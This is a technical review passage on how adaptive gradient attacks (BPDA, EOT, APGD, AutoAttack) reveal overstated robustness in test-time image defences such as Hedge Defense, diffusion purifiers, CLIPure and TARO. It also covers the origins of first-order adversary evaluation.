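Croce and colleagues recommend also transferring perturbed images that the static model still classifies correctly. Such an image may lie close to the decision boundary, and the refinement itself can push it across. AutoAttack's default settings discard these images and return clean ones, as with the differential-equation defence described earlier. Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy for Hedge Defense on one network with those settings, and 65.9% when they kept the perturbed images.

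Transfer is especially effective when a defence relies on the static model's first prediction, as the anti-adversary layer does. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) describes this problem for its own defence, which predicts a label and then suppresses neurons that are unimportant for it. If an image fools the static model, the defence uses the wrong label and adds no protection. To avoid this, the defence bases its first prediction on an average over noisy copies of the image.

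The attacker can also make images against one purifier and use them on another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over five draws. They then tested the images on eight other purifiers, all in front of the same ResNet-50. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without using gradients from the target purifiers or querying them. However, the ResNet-50 had no adversarial training, so the result is little evidence about purifiers placed in front of robust classifiers. Images made against weak purifiers also transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers.

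### Two evaluations of Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues tried two attacks that take their refinement into account. One added a single refinement step after every attack step. This disrupted the attack so much that measured robust accuracy rose above 80%. The other attack used the identity approximation. At each step, it

1. added fresh random noise to the current image and ran the whole refinement;
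2. computed the gradient of the attack loss at the refined image;
3. moved the incoming image in the direction of that gradient's sign and projected it back into the budget.

They tested this attack on a network from Carmon and colleagues (2019), who had used extra unlabelled images in its adversarial training.

| Attack | Accuracy of the static model | Accuracy with Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|
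| PGD on the static model | 63.17% | 66.38% |
| Identity approximation on the full defence | 67.08% | 65.78% |

The defence-aware attack lowered the accuracy of Hedge Defense by only 0.60 percentage points. Wu and colleagues concluded that the defence still improved accuracy by 2.61 points, from the static model's 63.17% to 65.78%.

Their main results already suggested that this attack was weak. On the same network, they ran nine attacks on the static model and counted an image as robust only if it was still classified correctly after every attack. By this measure, accuracy was 60.08% without Hedge Defense and 63.10% with it. Although none of the nine attacks took the refinement into account, together they lowered the full defence's accuracy more than the attack designed for it did.

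Croce and colleagues evaluated Hedge Defense again with their own implementation, because the official code was unavailable. They kept the identity approximation but strengthened the rest of the attack:

- They replaced PGD with APGD and ran it five times for 50 iterations, each time aiming for a different wrong class.
- Their attack loss used differences between logits, normalised so that scaling all the logits equally leaves the loss unchanged.
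- They averaged the gradient over four random draws at each step.
- They used five refinement steps while attacking and 20 when testing the finished images.
- They also transferred images from the static model and counted an image as robust only if it survived both attacks.

They tested three networks on 1,000 images each.

| Source of the static model | Static model alone | Hedge Defense, transfer from the static model | Hedge Defense, attack through five refinement steps | Hedge Defense, worst of both |
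|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

On the Carmon network, Hedge Defense scored the same as the static model. On the Gowal network, it scored two points lower, a difference of 20 images. On the transferred images alone, it would have appeared to gain 2.9 to 9.1 points. Attacking through the refinement removed almost all of this apparent gain, and combining the two attacks lowered accuracy by at most another 0.6 points.

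Both evaluations left out the Hessian-dependent term, so its absence can't explain why Wu and colleagues measured 65.78% on the Carmon network and Croce and colleagues measured 59.2%. Wu and colleagues had no such term to compute, because Hedge Defense uses sign steps. The smaller test set doesn't explain the gap either, since an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. About four points of the 6.6-point gap come from using a stronger attack than PGD, since they also appear for the static model, which has no refinement to differentiate. The other 2.6 points are the improvement that Wu and colleagues had attributed to their defence.

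Using one random draw per step probably weakened their attack. If the noise gives one entry of the gradient a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice its mean, a single draw has the correct sign about 69% of the time, and an average of four draws about 84%. PGD uses only the sign, so it moves the colour value the wrong way less often with four draws. But Croce and colleagues changed several parts of the attack together, and their results don't show how much each change contributed. The results also don't show how a version of Hedge Defense with plain gradient steps would perform, since its gradient would contain the Hessian.

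### Four other defences attacked with substitutes

Hedge Defense was one of nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined. Seven of the nine alter the input at test time, and two alter the network's activations or internal state. For each defence, they compared the accuracy its designers had reported, the accuracy under their own attack and the accuracy of the static model alone. The static model's accuracy matters as a baseline because many of the defences start from an adversarially trained network that is already robust.

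They tested on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for eight defences and 2/255 for the ninth. No single attack was the most effective against every defence, so they chose a combination of existing methods for each. Five of the combinations included BPDA. For some of the other defences, including those of Qian and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues, they could differentiate through the whole procedure. All nine defences were less robust than reported and took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as their static models.

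Four defences besides Hedge Defense lost all or nearly all of their apparent advantage under an attack that used BPDA. The earlier figures in the table come from attacks on the static model.

| Defence | Earlier figure | BPDA attack on the full defence | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), at 2/255 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
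| Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Shi and colleagues' defence changes the image so that the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered versions of it. It takes five PGD steps with each of eleven perturbation limits and keeps the result with the lowest loss. The exact gradient would have to go through all five steps and would still not account for any change in which limit the defence selects. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 1,000 iterations, averaging gradients over the intermediate images, and reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The lowest accuracy Shi and colleagues reported came from a single-step attack on the static model. That attack was often more effective than PGD, which was already a sign of a faulty evaluation, since a properly working iterative attack should do at least as well as a single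 step.

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that adds corrections to the network's internal activations and optimises these corrections for each image. They argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because differentiating through this optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues ran the optimisation, held the corrections fixed and differentiated only the final forward pass. This approximation, described earlier for defences that adapt parameters, omits the mixed second derivatives.

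Croce and colleagues changed one part of this attack at a time, so their results show the effect of each change. Chen and colleagues had reported 50% accuracy, but a reproduction with 20-step PGD on the static model gave 34.5%. Using the approximate gradient of the full defence in the same 20-step attack lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and replacing PGD with APGD lowered it further to 5.6%. Most of the reduction came from including the defence in the attack, even though the gradient was incomplete.

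Hwang and colleagues refine each image to make it look unperturbed to a discriminator, a network they train to detect adversarial images. Their adaptive attack combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, but it was no more effective than attacking the static model. Croce and colleagues used APGD with BPDA and found that adding the refinement made the classifier easier to attack. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 43.8%, 5.5 points below the static model. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 18.2% with the defence and 23.3% without it.

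Mao and colleagues refine images for 40 steps with a contrastive loss, which compares altered versions of the same image with versions of other images. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with BPDA and 16 random draws per step, and its accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the static model's. When they fixed the random seed, accuracy fell further, to 56.4%, so the randomness had made the defence look slightly stronger. To fit the experiment on one graphics processor, they used batches of 50 images instead of 512. They acknowledge that this could weaken the defence, which takes its comparison images from the same batch. However, their attacks on the static model gave almost the same results as in the original paper.

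### When the substitute fails

A successful approximate attack proves that a defence has a weakness, because the evaluator can run the full defence on the finished image and check the predicted label. For a randomised defence, the evaluator repeats this test over several draws. The test doesn't use the attacker's gradient, so an inaccurate gradient can make adversarial images harder to find but can't make a correctly classified image count as an error.

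A failed attack with an approximate gradient doesn't show that one with the exact gradient would also fail. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker has to find only one way around a defence, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Lee and Kim's results on diffusion purifiers show that attacks using the identity approximation can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Under these attacks, accuracy was 81.45% for DiffPure and 75.59% for GDMP, another diffusion purifier. Attacks through the shorter purifiers reduced these figures to 46.84% and 24.06%. Those attacks are also approximate, but they keep information about how purification responds to the input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also describe the identity approximation as ineffective for diffusion purifiers.

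The result for Hwang and colleagues' defence is more ambiguous on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With a budget of 12/255, the static model had 10.5% accuracy. The defence had 62.0% against transferred images and 29.1% against the BPDA attack, which fell to 25.0% when APGD was run for 1,000 iterations with ten restarts. The refinement still appears to help this weak classifier, but the attack didn't use the exact gradient and was still becoming more successful with more computation. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can produce a classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy on this task.

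These checks are still needed when the attack uses the exact gradient. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the attack differentiated exactly through the denoising steps, but extending it to 180 iterations and adding an APGD restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points on a sample of 20 pages. The identity approximation can also succeed where the exact gradient fails, as in the two-class example with $\eta = 0.3$. An evaluator can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail.

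## When has the full gradient changed the measured robustness?

Several refinement defences lost most of their measured robustness when an attacker differentiated through the refinement. Most of these evaluations also used a better optimiser, more restarts or more random draws, so the full gradient may explain only part of the fall. A direct test would change only the backward pass. Few published evaluations do this, but comparing their results gives some idea of how much the gradient contributed.

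### A single refinement step

Qian and colleagues train a discriminator, a second network that estimates an image's class and whether the image is adversarial. At test time, their defence takes one gradient step on the image to raise the discriminator's estimate that it is clean, changing each colour value by up to 16/255. They reported 65.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with APGD, backpropagating through this step, and reduced accuracy to 12.6%.

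But the static model's accuracy also collapsed, even though it has no refinement to differentiate. It fell from 65.40% under an earlier attack with 100 steps to 7.7% under APGD, which used the cross-entropy and a second loss that targeted each of the nine wrong classes. Stronger optimisation could therefore explain most of the full defence's fall as well.

The original results had already suggested that the static model's gradients were misleading. Qian and colleagues made adversarial images on several static models and tested them on the full defence. Images from the defence's own static model were less effective than images from a different adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues increased the number of restarts to 100 for this reason. They don't report the same attack with the refinement gradient detached, so we can't tell how much the full gradient added.

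It is also unclear whether this gradient contained a Hessian, because Croce and colleagues describe the step as normalised in one place and as PGD in another. A normalised step has a Hessian in its derivative, but the sign step that PGD usually takes does not. If the step was a sign step, the fall from 65.07% to 12.6% would not be evidence about second derivatives.

### Purification with a score network

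The evaluation of Yoon and colleagues' defence gives stronger evidence that the gradient matters. This defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, takes ten steps along the output of a score network, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs with fresh noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's budget for each colour value, so an attack gradient can vary a lot between draws.

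Yoon and colleagues measured 69.71% accuracy under PGD with EOT and the identity approximation. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the attacker doesn't need this approximation. The network outputs the score directly, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the whole purifier. They ran APGD for ten steps, averaging over 200 draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 33.7% on 1,000 images.

This gradient treats the purifier's step size as constant to keep the attack simple, although the step size depends on the image. Including that dependence made the attack no more effective. The static model had 0.0% robust accuracy, so the defence still appeared to help, but running the defence took 176 times as long.

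The new attack changed the optimiser and the number of draws as well as the gradient. However, Wesego and Rooshenas list two other results for this defence, which suggest that the gradient made most of the difference. With the same type of classifier, the defence had 70.01% accuracy under BPDA with EOT and 37.27% under PGD with EOT. In their own experiments, Wesego and Rooshenas run BPDA for 50 steps with 15 draws and PGD for 20 steps with 20 draws. If the listed results used similar settings, BPDA was much weaker despite taking more steps.

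### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers also let an attacker differentiate a network's output directly, but usually through many more steps. In some of the experiments described earlier, Lee and Kim changed only how they computed the gradient. Replacing adjoint gradients lowered measured accuracy by 8.5 points for one defence and by nearly 28 points, to 46.8%, for DiffPure.

The identity approximation was weaker still against DiffPure, leaving about 81% accuracy. Wesego and Rooshenas list almost the same figure for BPDA with EOT, 81.40%, and 51.25% for PGD with EOT, or 57.03% with a larger classifier. Their PGD figures are somewhat higher than Lee and Kim's 46.8%, but in both sets of results the identity approximation leaves accuracy about 30 points higher than a more complete gradient does.

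Exact gradients still take a lot of memory to compute for most of these defences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list 11 diffusion purifiers and mark nine as prone to running out of memory when an attacker differentiates through them. Many evaluators therefore attack a version with fewer steps, as Lee and Kim recommended. *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) instead used the same number of steps in the attack as in the defence. This removes the error from differentiating a shortened purifier, but takes more computation.

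Yeh and colleagues also designed their defence so that adaptive attacks need a lot of computation. At each denoising step, a second network pushes the image away from the classifier's decision boundary, and the most elaborate version runs two diffusion processes. They describe a trade-off between an attack's effectiveness and the computation it needs. High measured accuracy for such a defence may mean only that the evaluator lacked the computing power to run enough attack steps or random draws, and an attacker with more computing power might still succeed.

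Newer attacks on diffusion purifiers often change the attack loss as well as the gradient. DiffAttack, from Kang and colleagues, computes exact gradients one segment at a time and adds a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images off course. The added loss gives the attacker a signal at many stages of purification, so the attack depends less on a gradient passed back from the classifier through every step. DiffHammer, from 2024, replaces the plain average over random draws with a loss based on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for problems with hidden variables. Wang, Zheng and colleagues rate DiffHammer as less effective than their own attack, which uses PGD, EOT and a short purifier. They have a stake in that comparison. The attacks also differ in several ways, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

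DiffBreak, from Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), also changes which perturbations the attacker may use. Its low-frequency attack makes gradual changes across the image and limits them with LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look to a person. It sets no maximum change for each colour value. Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack for 100 steps with 20 draws per step, in three trials of 64 images. Accuracy was 0.0% both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for a purifier that denoises the image once.

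These zeros can't be compared with the 46.8% measured at 8/255, because DiffBreak can change individual colour values by more than 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas note that DiffBreak's perturbations stay closer to the statistics of natural images, which makes them harder for a denoiser to remove. Some of its success therefore comes from the kind of perturbation it uses.

### CLIPure's missing gradient

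*CLIPure* is a defence whose designers later found that their evaluation had lost part of the gradient by mistake. It refines an image's embedding, the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces, by taking ten gradient steps of size 30. There are two variants:

- CLIPure-Cos raises the cosine similarity between the embedding and CLIP's vector for the text "a photo of a."
- CLIPure-Diff raises an estimate of the embedding's likelihood under a diffusion model.

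The original evaluation ran the gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack for 100 iterations, but without the software setting that keeps the inner gradients differentiable. The mistake affected both variants and all the main experiments. The researchers acknowledge at the start of the experiments in the current version of the paper that this was not a genuine adaptive attack. But the abstract still reports CLIPure-Cos's robust accuracy from the faulty evaluation, 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on ImageNet.

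The table shows the original and later results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Evaluators | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, inner gradients detached | *CLIPure* | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | *CLIPure* | 3.32% | 74.61% |
| AutoAttack, inner gradients preserved | Wesego and Rooshenas | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The corrected evaluation in *CLIPure* doesn't include an attack that preserves the inner gradients. It uses Square instead, and stops testing CLIPure-Cos on its own after that variant's early results. A new BPDA attack reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%, and *CLIPure* concludes that both variants are fundamentally vulnerable to white-box attacks. Yet the summary at the end of the same appendix still calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" and the new state of the art. At most, the results support a claim about black-box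 attacks. The appendix also still contains a table of earlier BPDA results, with 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff and 93.5% for CLIPure-Cos.

Even the black-box comparison has a problem. Averaged over 13 datasets, CLIPure-Diff kept about 60% accuracy under Square, while two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, kept about 4%. But in this comparison FARE and TeCoA have identical clean accuracy on every dataset, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10, where the paper's original experiments give them 77.7% and 79.6%. The new clean accuracies are almost the same as ordinary CLIP's, so the evaluation may not have loaded the adversarially trained weights. If so, CLIPure-Diff's lead of more than 50 points is over models with no defence.

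In the original results, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy on a dataset of car photographs rose from 65.9% to 66.3% when the attack budget increased from 2/255 to 4/255. An attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so a working attack should do at least as well. The researchers first attributed the difference to the defence's randomness, but now attribute it mainly to the missing gradients.

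### Why CLIPure-Cos gave little protection

The refinement in CLIPure-Cos is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $a$ be the image's embedding and $b$ the text vector, both scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. The gradient of the similarity with respect to $a$ is $b - ca$, so one step of size 30 gives

$$a' = a + 30(b - ca) = (1-30c)\,a + 30\,b.$$

The algorithm then scales $a'$ back to length 1 and repeats the step. If $c = 0.2$, the factor $1-30c$ is $-5$, so the first step reverses the image's contribution to the vector. The second step reverses it again and, after scaling, gives about $0.95a + 0.17b$. After all ten steps, the vector is about $0.87a + 0.35b$.

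Since $b$ is the same for every image, most of what distinguishes one image from another survives. This explains why CLIPure-Cos keeps CLIP's accuracy on clean images despite its very large steps. *CLIPure* gives a similar explanation: the embedding swings back towards its original direction after an even number of steps. But an attacker's change to the embedding survives in the same way, so under Square, CLIPure-Cos was about as vulnerable on CIFAR-10 as ordinary CLIP, which kept 4.10% accuracy.

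The same calculation shows that a detached gradient can represent this defence badly. Consider a small change to the embedding that is perpendicular to both $a$ and $b$, so that $c$ stays the same to first order. Before scaling, the first step multiplies this change by $-5$. The identity contributes $1$ to this factor and the Hessian-dependent term contributes $-6$, so an attacker who drops the Hessian-dependent term gets a factor of $1$, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size.

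The exact factor over all ten steps, including the scaling, is about 0.87. If the software treats each refinement gradient as a constant, each factor of $1-30c$ becomes 1, but the gradient still shrinks each time the algorithm scales a long vector back to length 1. The ten-step factor is then less than a trillionth. It has the correct sign because ten reversals cancel, but it would round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it could still guide a sign-based attack.

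Rounding may therefore not explain why the original attack failed. The *CLIPure* researchers attribute the failure to backpropagation stopping at the refined embedding. If so, the attack's gradient omitted the path through each step's starting point as well as the second derivatives.

Preserving the inner gradients corrects the original mistake, and the 0.0% results confirm that both variants fail. But for CLIPure-Diff, at least, BPDA was enough to defeat the defence almost completely, so a correctly implemented attack without second derivatives would also have exposed the weakness.

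### TARO's evaluation of itself and other defences

Wesego and Rooshenas argue that evaluators must differentiate through the whole refinement, which gives the attack gradient derived earlier, and they use CLIPure as a case study. They were also proposing a competing defence, TARO, so they had an interest in showing that earlier results were too high. But the *CLIPure* researchers acknowledge the mistake, which makes the correction more credible.

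The main PGD results for TARO use a one-step approximation to the gradient. Only a smaller experiment, with AutoAttack, uses the gradient through all the steps. The table compares these results with those from BPDA. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a static model that has no robustness of its own. TARO-2 combines denoised images from two noise levels, while Score-Opt-O uses one noise level at a time. AAOpt, an earlier defence by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations, and TARO-2-AA combines AAOpt with TARO-2.

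| Defence | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT, one-step gradient | AutoAttack with EOT, full refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 81.36% | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 91.36% | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.90% | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 92.49% | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2's accuracy was 17 points lower under the attack through the full refinement than under the main PGD attack. The full-refinement attack used only 128 images, so its result has a standard error of about four points, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The best available estimate of TARO-2's robust accuracy is therefore about 71%, which is still an upper bound. This is much closer to the 65–66% that Wesego and Rooshenas list for adversarially trained networks of the same type, although those figures come from a different attack.

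The fall could come from the full gradient, from AutoAttack's stronger optimisation or from both. Running AutoAttack with the one-step gradient and PGD with the full gradient on the same images would help to separate the two effects. Published results for the other defences don't show which is responsible, because AAOpt and TARO-2-AA had almost the same accuracy under both attacks.

Score-Opt-O's accuracy was higher under the full attack than under PGD. This can happen because a more complete gradient doesn't guarantee a better attack, as the two-class example showed, but the two results may also come from different settings. Wesego and Rooshenas say they matched the number of random draws for TARO and the baselines they reimplemented, including AAOpt, but the Score-Opt-O figure may come from earlier work.

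The full attack may also contain less information than its name suggests. As described earlier, TARO holds its target image fixed while it computes each refinement gradient. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA go further, because both parts of their refinement loss have the form

$$\ell(x) = v^\top x,$$

where $v$ depends on the current image but the algorithm treats it as constant. The gradient of this loss is simply $v$. If the attack also treats $v$ as constant, the Jacobian of a plain refinement step is exactly the identity. Backpropagating through every step would then give nothing more than the identity approximation, even with the correct software settings for the inner gradient. To obtain the real derivative, the attacker has to leave the defence's update unchanged but let $v$ vary with the image during the backward pass. If the evaluation didn't do this, it could explain why the full attack was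 no stronger than PGD against these two defences.

In the earlier test, Wesego and Rooshenas removed the command that treats these quantities as constant, and robust accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.8 points across four versions of TARO. But they ran it with the PGD attack, which uses the one-step approximation, so the test can't show how much an attacker would gain by differentiating through the whole refinement with the command removed. For TARO-2, that gain could be large, since the attack through the full refinement had already found many adversarial images that PGD missed.

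They also tested AAOpt and TARO-2-AA with DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. AAOpt kept 85.41% accuracy and TARO-2-AA kept 90.10%, while the standard diffusion purifiers fell to zero. When they made the adversarial images on DiffPure and transferred them to the two defences, accuracy was 93.2% and 94.7%. The direct attack was stronger, as it should be if its gradients carry useful information about the defence. These results don't include TARO-2, the version that lost 17 points when attacked through the full refinement.

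## Why did evaluations settle on first-order adversaries?

The attacks described so far use values or gradients of the attack loss, and none computes its curvature. Evaluators had little reason to add curvature after 2017, when Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is a "universal" adversary among attacks that use gradients. Gradient attacks also take little computation, and shared software later made them the standard test.

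### The universality claim

Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks, including attacks that nobody had tried yet. They described robust training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss. The developer solves the outer one by choosing network parameters $\theta$ that make this highest loss small on average. If the highest loss for a given image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

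The guarantee depends on solving the inner problem well. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, and gradient ascent may stop at one far below the highest. Earlier researchers had considered the problem intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues instead tested how much PGD's result depends on where it starts.

### What the restarts measured

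Mądry and colleagues attacked networks trained with and without adversarial examples, starting each run at a random point within the budget. In plots of 20 runs around the same image, the loss rose in a similar way each time and levelled off after a few steps. In a larger test, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses were close together for both kinds of network, with no extreme outliers, but they were much lower after adversarial training. (The histograms in the paper's first version show only 200 restarts per image, although its text already mentions about 100,000.)

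The runs had found many separate maxima of similar height. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

From these measurements, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They concluded that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist "all current approaches". They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima might exist, but expected these to be hard to find with first-order methods.

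The experiment supports a narrower claim, about PGD from random starts. If 100,000 random starts produce no outlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts would lead PGD to one. With 200 starts, the limit is 1.5%. But every restart used the same algorithm, so the experiment can't show what a different one would find. Random starts also cover very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. A box half as wide in every direction as the region allowed by the budget fills $2^{-3072}$ of that region's volume, so a random start would almost certainly miss the box, although PGD might still reach it from outside.

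Attack runs that reach similar losses can also end in different labels. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 40-step PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts. For some images, a small difference in the final loss determined whether the attack succeeded.

Mądry and colleagues also tried PGD with a loss based on differences between logits, and adversarial images made using other networks. None of these attacks was stronger than PGD with cross-entropy at its best settings. On CIFAR-10, for instance, 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and 30 steps with the logit-based loss reduced it to 46.8%. But all the white-box attacks in these comparisons were PGD or its single-step version, so they were a weak test of a claim about every first-order method. The later version of the paper also reports that PGD greatly overstated the MNIST network's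 robustness to perturbations measured in Euclidean distance, probably because of gradient masking.

### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues compared the first-order adversary to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. Cryptographers usually consider only attackers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the length of the key. Mądry and colleagues likewise limited the attacker to gradient methods, a limit they thought suited machine learning better because the computational complexity of its problems is still poorly understood. Almost all practical optimisation in the field uses first-order methods, so they regarded first-order attacks as "in some sense, universal" for current practice.

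The comparison with cryptography explains why a limit on the attacker can be reasonable, but the cryptographic guarantee is stronger. A typical security proof in cryptography shows that any efficient attacker who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard, so it covers efficient methods that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues inferred PGD's strength from experiments and have no proof that a first-order attacker who beats it would have to solve a hard problem.

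Restricting attackers to gradients also excludes less than it appears to, because they can still estimate curvature by comparing gradients at two nearby images, as shown earlier. An attacker with enough compute to run PGD usually has enough to do this.

### Why the sign step works so well

Near the current image, the loss is approximately linear. If its gradient is $g$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $g^\top\delta$. Under a maximum-norm budget, the sign step gives the largest possible value of this expression:

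$$g^\top\delta \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon\sum_i |g_i| \quad\text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

$$g^\top\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) \;=\; \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

The first line gives an upper bound for every allowed perturbation, and the second shows that the sign step reaches it. The pixel range doesn't change the argument, because each colour value still has separate limits and the best choice is to move it as far as they allow.

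The sign step can raise the linearised loss much more than a plain gradient step. For $g = (1, 3)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sign step raises it by 0.4, while the longest plain gradient step that fits the budget, $(0.033, 0.1)$, raises it by 0.33. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the sign step raises it about three times as much as the longest plain step, because a few large entries of the plain step reach the budget while most are still far below it.

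The local linearity measure of Qin and colleagues, described earlier, gives a bound on how far a single sign step can fall short of the best attack when the loss is curved. If a linear prediction of the loss is never wrong by more than $\gamma$ within the budget, the loss after the sign step is at most $2\gamma$ below the true maximum. One $\gamma$ allows for the prediction being too high at the sign step, and the other for its being too low at the best perturbation. With $\gamma = 0.1$, no attack can raise the cross-entropy by more than 0.2 beyond what a single sign step achieves, but with $\gamma = 10$ the limit is 20, which is too loose to be useful. Networks trained against multi-step attacks had values of around 0.1, so first-order attacks on them have a sound theoretical basis. The argument doesn't apply to a network with a highly curved loss or to a refinement defence whose output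 jumps.

### Many cheap steps

Suppose an attack that uses curvature needs ten Hessian-vector products to choose each step. Each product takes about as long as two gradients, so with the ordinary gradient included, one step takes about as long as 21 PGD steps. PGD can therefore take about 105 steps in the time this attack takes five, and the attack must make up for this with better steps. If it also keeps only the sign of the result, the extra computation matters only for colour values where it changes the sign of the step.

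More steps and restarts make PGD stronger, up to a point. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and no restarts to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Keeping computation low matters even more in adversarial training, where the developer has to attack every batch of images. With seven PGD steps per batch, training takes about eight times as many gradient evaluations as standard training, and a more elaborate attack would need even more.

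### AutoAttack: a standard set of attacks

PGD still left many choices to the evaluator, and poor choices made defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as two main causes of its failures. They added that most papers relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings.

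| Attack | Information it uses | Standard budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients of the cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted logit loss | Gradients of a normalised difference between logits | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
| FAB, targeted | Logits and their gradients, to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
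| Square | Output scores only, in a random search | 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each update also includes some of the previous one as momentum. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

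The second loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. If the true class's logit leads by 20, the other classes together have a probability of around $10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient can then round to zero. Multiplying all the logits by the same large number can cause this without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore divide one logit difference by another:

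$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i\neq y}s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves this difference of logits ratio (DLR) unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with the targeted version of this loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an evaluation using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported for all nine randomised models.

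AutoAttack doesn't use second derivatives either, so a lack of them didn't cause these failures. Another comparison by Croce and Hein suggests that the loss mattered more than the optimiser. Across their models for the maximum norm, the most reliable version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the untargeted DLR loss. APGD left 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, and changing the optimiser lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9.

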